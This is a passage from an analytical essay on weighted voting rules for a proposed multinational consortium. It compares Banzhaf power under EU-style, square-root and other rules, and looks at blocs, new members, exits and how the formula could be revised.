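During the planning of the IMF in the 1940s, the United States had 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority, so that it could block them. According to Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes replied that groups of smaller countries could use the same threshold to block American proposals. The United States got its high threshold. Leech calculated the threshold's effects using the 1999 distribution of votes and concluded that Keynes had been right.

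The nine-member results support Keynes too. The United States' power to initiate is 35% under the EU rule with the clause, which gives it no veto, and 22% under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, which gives it one. Under the square-root rule it has no veto, and its power to initiate is only 20% because it needs a large share of its partners' votes to pass anything. If American leaders mainly want the consortium to get things done, the EU rule serves them better than the other two.

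But removing the four-member clause from the EU rule gives the United States a veto and also raises its power to initiate from 35% to 41%. With the clause, six partners can pass a decision without the United States, so its support matters less often. Keynes's warning concerns vetoes that come from a high threshold. A leading state that gets a veto because a treaty drops a protection for the others does not lose power to initiate.

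The choice is simpler for the eight partners, because each has a higher power to initiate under the EU rule with the clause than under any of the other three. New Zealand's is 14%, compared with 2% under the square-root rule, and Japan's is 21%, compared with 13%. This is mainly because 37% of all combinations of members can pass a proposal under the EU rule with the clause, while less than a fifth can under the square-root rule or MacAskill's rule. Passing a proposal is easier under all four rules than in the present EU Council, where Petróczy and Csató found that 13.2% of combinations can do so.

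Leech recommends that the IMF decide everything by simple majority, which would also increase American influence there. In a consortium where the United States has more than half of the votes, that rule would let it pass every decision alone, so its partners need either a higher threshold or a second count.

### If the eight partners vote together

All the figures so far assume that each member votes independently. MacAskill would like the partners to negotiate with the United States as a coalition. If they also voted as a bloc after joining, the consortium would in effect have two voters, and the results would be very different.

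If the eight partners voted together under the EU rule with its four-member clause, they could pass or block any decision, and the United States would have no power. The same is true under the square-root rule, because the partners' 74.5% of the votes is above the quota. Under the EU rule without the clause, or MacAskill's rule for major decisions, neither side could pass anything without the other, so they would have equal power. Under MacAskill's rule for ordinary decisions, the United States would still win every vote.

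American negotiators would probably focus on this case, because a Banzhaf index of 20% or 24% would not reassure them much if the other members could reduce it to zero by cooperating. The partners could answer that eight governments with different industries and different relations with China will seldom agree on everything, and that the United States has many ways to win one of them over. This answer is stronger under the square-root rule, where the United States usually needs only one defector, than under the EU rule, where it needs three.

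The partners would also have less reason to worry about deadlock under those two rules than under the ones that give both sides a veto.

### If the Five Eyes vote together

A more likely bloc is the Five Eyes, which leaves the four chip-supply countries, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands.

The Five Eyes have five members and 63.4% of the population, just short of the 65% the EU rule requires. Adding any one of the other four countries takes them past 65% and brings them to six members, so it does not matter whether the treaty includes the four-member clause. MacAskill's rule for major decisions produces the same result, because the five founders need only one more member to make six. Under all three rules, the bloc's Banzhaf index is 79% and each chip-supply country's is 5%. The chip-supply countries can block a decision only if all four refuse to support it.

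The square-root rule gives the chip-supply countries more protection. The Five Eyes have 56.1% of the votes and need 69%, which they can reach with Japan alone or with any two of Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands. The bloc's Banzhaf index is 55%, compared with 18% for Japan and 9% for each of the other three. The Five Eyes and Germany together fall only about 0.2 percentage points short of the quota. A two-thirds quota would give them a majority without a third partner, increasing Germany's power and reducing that of South Korea and the Netherlands.

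The EU rule with its clause protects the partners best against the United States acting alone, but hardly at all against the Five Eyes voting together, because New Zealand adds as much to the count of members as Japan does. The square-root rule lets the United States block with a single ally, but makes it harder for the Five Eyes to pass decisions that the chip-supply countries oppose. Japan and Germany should therefore prefer the square-root rule if they expect the Five Eyes to vote together. They would have more power under it than under the EU rule even if every member voted independently.

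New Zealand's interests are less obvious. Its Banzhaf index is three times as high under the EU rule as under the square-root rule, but it would gain from the EU rule only if it was willing to vote against the United States, its largest ally. If it always voted with the United States, it would just add one more member to the American side.

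## Keeping the balance when members join, leave or grow

The results for the nine founders hold only while those nine are the only members. When a state joins or leaves, every member's voting share changes, and the number of votes needed for a decision may change too. A member can gain power when it would expect to lose it.

### More power from a smaller share of the votes

Brams and Affuso (1976) showed in *Power and size* that when a new member joins, an existing member's voting power can rise even though its share of the votes falls. They called this the paradox of new members and found real cases in the American Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers.

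*Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) includes two related examples. In the first, three members have 3, 2 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 5. Only the largest member has a veto, and the Banzhaf indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. In the second, a fourth member joins with one vote, and the quota stays at 5. The two middle members can now pass a decision with the newcomer, so the largest member loses its veto. Each middle member's share of the votes falls from 29% to 25%, but its share of the power rises from 20% to 25%.

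The second example starts with the same three members and a quota of 4, a simple majority. Any two members can pass a decision, so each has a third of the power. When the fourth joins, a simple majority becomes 5 of 8. The largest member's share of the votes falls from 43% to 38%, but its power rises to 42%. It can't pass a decision with only the newcomer, because they have four votes between them. The largest member gains power because the two middle members can no longer pass a decision on their own.

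Drouvelis and colleagues tested both cases on 160 students, who bargained in small groups over how to divide 120 points. In theory, the newcomer should raise a middle member's average earnings from 1 point to about 30 in the first case, and the largest member's from 40 to about 45 in the second. Average earnings moved in the predicted direction in both cases. The experiment shows that the paradox can occur in actual bargaining as well as in the power indices, though students dividing points are a poor stand-in for governments.

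When Greece joined the European Community in 1981, the existing members kept their votes and the percentage needed to pass a decision, hoping to preserve the balance. Luxembourg's power index rose anyway. Brams and Affuso warned in a 1985 paper, quoted by Drouvelis and colleagues, that if governments choose weights without calculating power, the effects may be "not only unanticipated but also bizarre".

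### Six new EU members, or nine

The EU's current rule could produce the same paradox. Kovács and colleagues calculated the effect of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia all joining. The EU's population would grow by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed to pass a decision would rise from 15 to 19. The smallest current members would gain power, and the largest would lose the most.

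Part of this comes from rounding. Since 55% of 33 members is 18.15, the requirement rounds up to 19, almost a whole state more. This makes the state requirement harder to meet relative to the population requirement. Because every state's vote counts equally toward the state requirement, power moves toward small members.

If Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine joined as well, the requirement would rise by just one more state, to 20, and the population would be 14.5% above today's. Every present member would have less power than it has today. Ukraine would rank fifth, with a Banzhaf index of 5.4%, ahead of Poland with 4.9%. That ranking is based on a 2022 figure of nearly 41 million Ukrainians. If the true number is more than about a tenth lower, Poland would stay ahead.

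If France and Germany voted as a bloc, they would lose slightly less power with nine new members than with six. Their joint power index would fall from 18.4% to 14.6% with nine and to 14.0% with six. A government would overlook this effect if it judged each accession by the size of the new member.

### When a member leaves

Britain's departure had the opposite effect. When the EU went from 28 members to 27, the number of states needed fell from 16 to 15. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) compares the actual change with two alternatives: keeping the requirement at 16 states, and using the Jagiellonian Compromise. The table shows the change in each member's Banzhaf index.

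| Member | Actual rule (15 states) | If 16 states were still needed | Jagiellonian Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +17% | −3% | +9% |
| Poland | +29% | +11% | +9% |
| Czechia | +4% | +11% | +9% |
| Malta | −4% | +24% | +9% |

The eight smallest states lost power even though their share of both counts had grown. Under the Jagiellonian Compromise, every remaining member would have gained almost equally, which is an advantage of using a single count and a quota that adjusts by formula.

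The next exit would help small states, because 55% of 26 members still rounds up to 15. If Czechia left, for example, *Brexit* estimates that Malta's Shapley–Shubik index would rise by about 28% and Germany's would fall by about 3%, after adjusting for the lost Czech payments. An entry can also help small states. Kirsch and colleagues found that if an independent Scotland, with 5 million people, joined the 27, Germany would lose 11% of its power, mainly because the number of states required would return to 16.

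Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2022), in *Exits from the European Union and Their Effect on Power Distribution*, asked which exits the other members would approve if each government cared only about its own power. Only Poland's exit would win a qualified majority. Most other exits would give at least 20 states more power, but those states would have too small a share of the population to approve the exit. No government would vote on this basis alone, but the results show that some members can gain power when another leaves.

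In a consortium of nine, losing one member could do much more damage. If New Zealand, the smallest member, left and the other eight kept the EU rule, a decision would still need five states. Any five would leave only three opponents, too few to block under the four-member clause. The population test could therefore never change a result, and all eight members would have equal power. The American share of voting power would fall from 20.3% to 12.5%.

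Voting power is also worth less when a departing member takes its funding with it. Petróczy and colleagues account for this by multiplying each member's power index by the share of the budget that remains. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States provides 78% of the founders' money. If it left and the eight partners shared power equally, each partner's share of the decisive votes would rise from 9.4% to 12.5%, but the project would have less than a quarter of its funds.

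### China joins the nine

If China joined, its roughly 1,410 million people would make up 65% of the enlarged consortium's population, but square-root weights would give it 34% of the votes. The Jagiellonian formula would raise the quota from 69.1% to 71.2%. The nine founders would together have only 65.8% of the votes, so China could block every decision alone. It could still do so, narrowly, if the quota were two thirds.

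The table compares the Banzhaf indices before and after China's entry, under the square-root rule and under the EU rule with its four-member clause.

| Member | Square-root rule, before | After | EU rule, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 28.0% | – | 19.2% |
| United States | 24.3% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Germany | 13.2% | 8.9% | 11.4% | 9.0% |
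| Netherlands | 5.6% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| New Zealand | 2.6% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Can China block alone? | – | yes | – | no |

Under the square-root rule, the United States keeps most of its share of the power but loses its near-veto. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept this, because the United States would need two partners to block a decision instead of one, while China could block one alone.

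The EU rule prevents the Chinese veto, because any seven of the ten members could pass a decision whatever their population. But no group without China could reach 65% of the population, and any group of six with China would exceed it. The population test would therefore depend only on China's vote, and the United States would have exactly as much power as New Zealand. New Zealand's index would rise even though its share of both the membership and the population had fallen, which is another case of the paradox of new members.

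Square-root weights make large members less dominant but don't limit any member's share. China has 4.1 times as many people as the United States and would have twice as many votes. Under the Jagiellonian formula's quota, if one country joined the nine members, it could block decisions alone if it had more than about 956 million people. Only China and India are that large. A large newcomer's veto also depends on who else is a member. If China and India both joined, each would have about a quarter of the votes and neither could block alone.

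A low enough cap would solve the problem. The largest member needs a partner to block a decision only if its share of the votes is no more than 100% minus the quota, which is 28.8% here. If votes were capped at 25% and the excess was shared among the other members in proportion to their votes, China could block with the help of any member except New Zealand. The United States has the same position among the original nine.

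### Growth can end a minority's protection

The balance can shift even if no country joins or leaves. The Five Eyes countries have five of the nine founders' seats and 63.4% of the founders' combined population, so under the EU rule they need one more partner to pass a decision. If their combined population grew by 2 million a year and that of the other four founders fell by 1 million a year, the Five Eyes would reach the required 65% in about nine years. Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands could then no longer block a decision that all the Five Eyes countries supported.

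Frequent updates would not prevent this, and they would make the change happen on a set date in January. Old figures would only postpone it, and would give shrinking countries votes for people they no longer have. A sensible compromise would be to update population figures every year but publish the resulting voting power a year before it takes effect, so that members have time to react. Weights based on money need slower updates, perhaps using a five-year average, or a rich member could buy votes shortly before an important decision.

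### What the treaty should hold constant

When membership changes, a treaty can keep the quota at the same percentage of the total votes, the same number of votes, or the same number of votes below the total. Kirsch and colleagues describe these options for when members leave, but the same options apply when members join. Suppose the nine founders have 70 votes in total, with each member's votes set by the rounded square root of its population, and a decision needs 49 votes. China then joins with 38 votes.

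| What stays the same | Votes needed, out of 108 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The percentage (70%) | 76 | China can block alone |
| The number needed to pass (49) | 49 | China and Japan can pass decisions by themselves |
| The number needed to block (22) | 87 | China can block alone, and every old blocking minority keeps its power |

Fixing the number of votes needed to pass a decision is unsafe, because a threshold of 49 is less than half the votes once the total grows to 108. Fixing the number needed to block reassures existing members but makes decisions harder each time a member joins. A percentage is the best default, as long as someone checks the effects of rounding. Under the EU's 55% rule, nine members need five votes (56%), ten need six (60%) and eleven need seven (64%), but twelve still need only seven (58%).

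Rules that set a fixed number of members also need to change as the membership does. A rule that blocking a decision takes at least four members makes the population count irrelevant in a body of eight and is easy to meet in a body of 30. The treaty could instead set the minimum as a fraction of the members and include a table listing the number required at each membership size.

### Automatic or negotiated weights

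Życzkowski and Słomczyński consider it a crucial advantage that their system is easy to extend. When a member joins, formulas determine its votes and the new quota, so members don't have to bargain over them. Under the formula that uses only the number of members, the quota falls from 60.9% with 27 members to 60.7% with 28.

A treaty could also fix the intended distribution of power and have a computer calculate the weights to achieve it. According to *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026), Banzhaf saw weighted voting as this kind of optimisation problem, in which a representative's chance of casting the decisive vote should be proportional to the size of the constituency. The paper mentions county governments in New York State as present-day examples of weighted voting. Dennis Leech proposed a similar method for the EU's 2004 enlargement, adjusting the weights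 until power and population matched closely enough. However, governments would have to trust a program whose results few of their citizens could check.

Negotiators can handle a case like China's, which a formula would get badly wrong, but they often misjudge what they are bargaining for. Kovács and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kaisa Herne and Hannu Nurmi of a possible enlargement to Sweden, Norway, Finland and Austria. It found that Sweden would have been better off with four votes than with five.

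The two methods can be combined. The formula could apply automatically to most newcomers, but members would have to renegotiate if an entry would create a sole veto or leave an existing member without any power. Taiwan or France could then join without reopening the treaty, while China's entry would require a new negotiation.

### One European seat or 27

Under square-root weights, a state that split into two equal halves would have 41% more votes in total. The treaty must therefore specify whether the EU can join as one member or only as separate states.

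If the EU replaced Germany and the Netherlands with a single seat for its 452 million people, it would have about 27% of the square-root votes and the United States 23%. If all 27 states joined separately, they would together have about 61% and the American share would fall to 12%. The EU's share of the consortium's population would be 41% either way.

Separate seats are fairer if European governments vote independently, as they did on Mercosur. But the United States would fear that they might vote together, and their combined 61% of the votes is more than enough to block any proposal. A single seat avoids this problem, but the EU would then need its own rule for settling disagreements over how to vote. If that rule were unanimity, one European government could force the whole EU to abstain, which has the same effect as a no vote in any body where the quota is a share of all the votes.

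### Who can change the formula

Every new voting formula takes power from some members. If changing the formula requires unanimity, those members can keep an outdated one indefinitely. If a simple majority is enough, members who already hold most of the votes can give themselves more. The usual solution is to require a large majority, but the IMF's 85% threshold lets the United States block cuts to the voting share that gives it its veto.

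A consortium could require the same majority for changing the formula as for its most important decisions, and let no single member block the change. The leading state would probably refuse this unless it kept a guaranteed minimum share of the votes, like the one Intelsat created by limiting newcomers' combined share. Admissions should need the same majority, because members who can freely admit others can shift the balance without changing the formula.

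If the old weights continue when members fail to agree on new ones, the members that benefit from them have a strong reason to stall. The treaty could instead provide that a standard formula takes effect after a fixed period, say two years. Members that gain from the old weights would then have to offer the others something to keep them.

### Signs that the formula needs revision

Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014), in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, followed the EU Council from 1958 to the Treaty of Lisbon by tracking the members' power, the Council's capacity to act and how proportional the voting system was. A consortium's secretariat could calculate all of these before each accession and whenever the data change. Some results should lead to a review at once:

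- A member gains a sole veto that the treaty did not intend, or its vote can no longer change any result.
- One of two counts stops affecting decisions, as the population count would in a consortium of eight.
- The share of combinations that can pass a decision drops sharply. Under the EU rule, China's entry would reduce it from 37% to 29%.
- A member's power moves well away from the target the founders chose, even though its size has hardly changed.

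The secretariat should repeat the calculation for likely blocs, because figures for individual states can miss changes in a bloc's power. Szczypińska (2018), in *Who Gains More Power in the EU after Brexit?*, examined coalitions as well as single states. Kovács and colleagues report that she found countries outside the euro would have more trouble forming a blocking minority after Britain left, while net contributors to the EU budget would remain strong.

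If members keep postponing votes they expect to lose, or if the largest few settle matters among themselves before the board meets, the formula may no longer match what members will accept. These signs are harder to measure than a change in the Banzhaf index, and they may have causes that new weights cannot fix, such as a loss of trust in the leading state.
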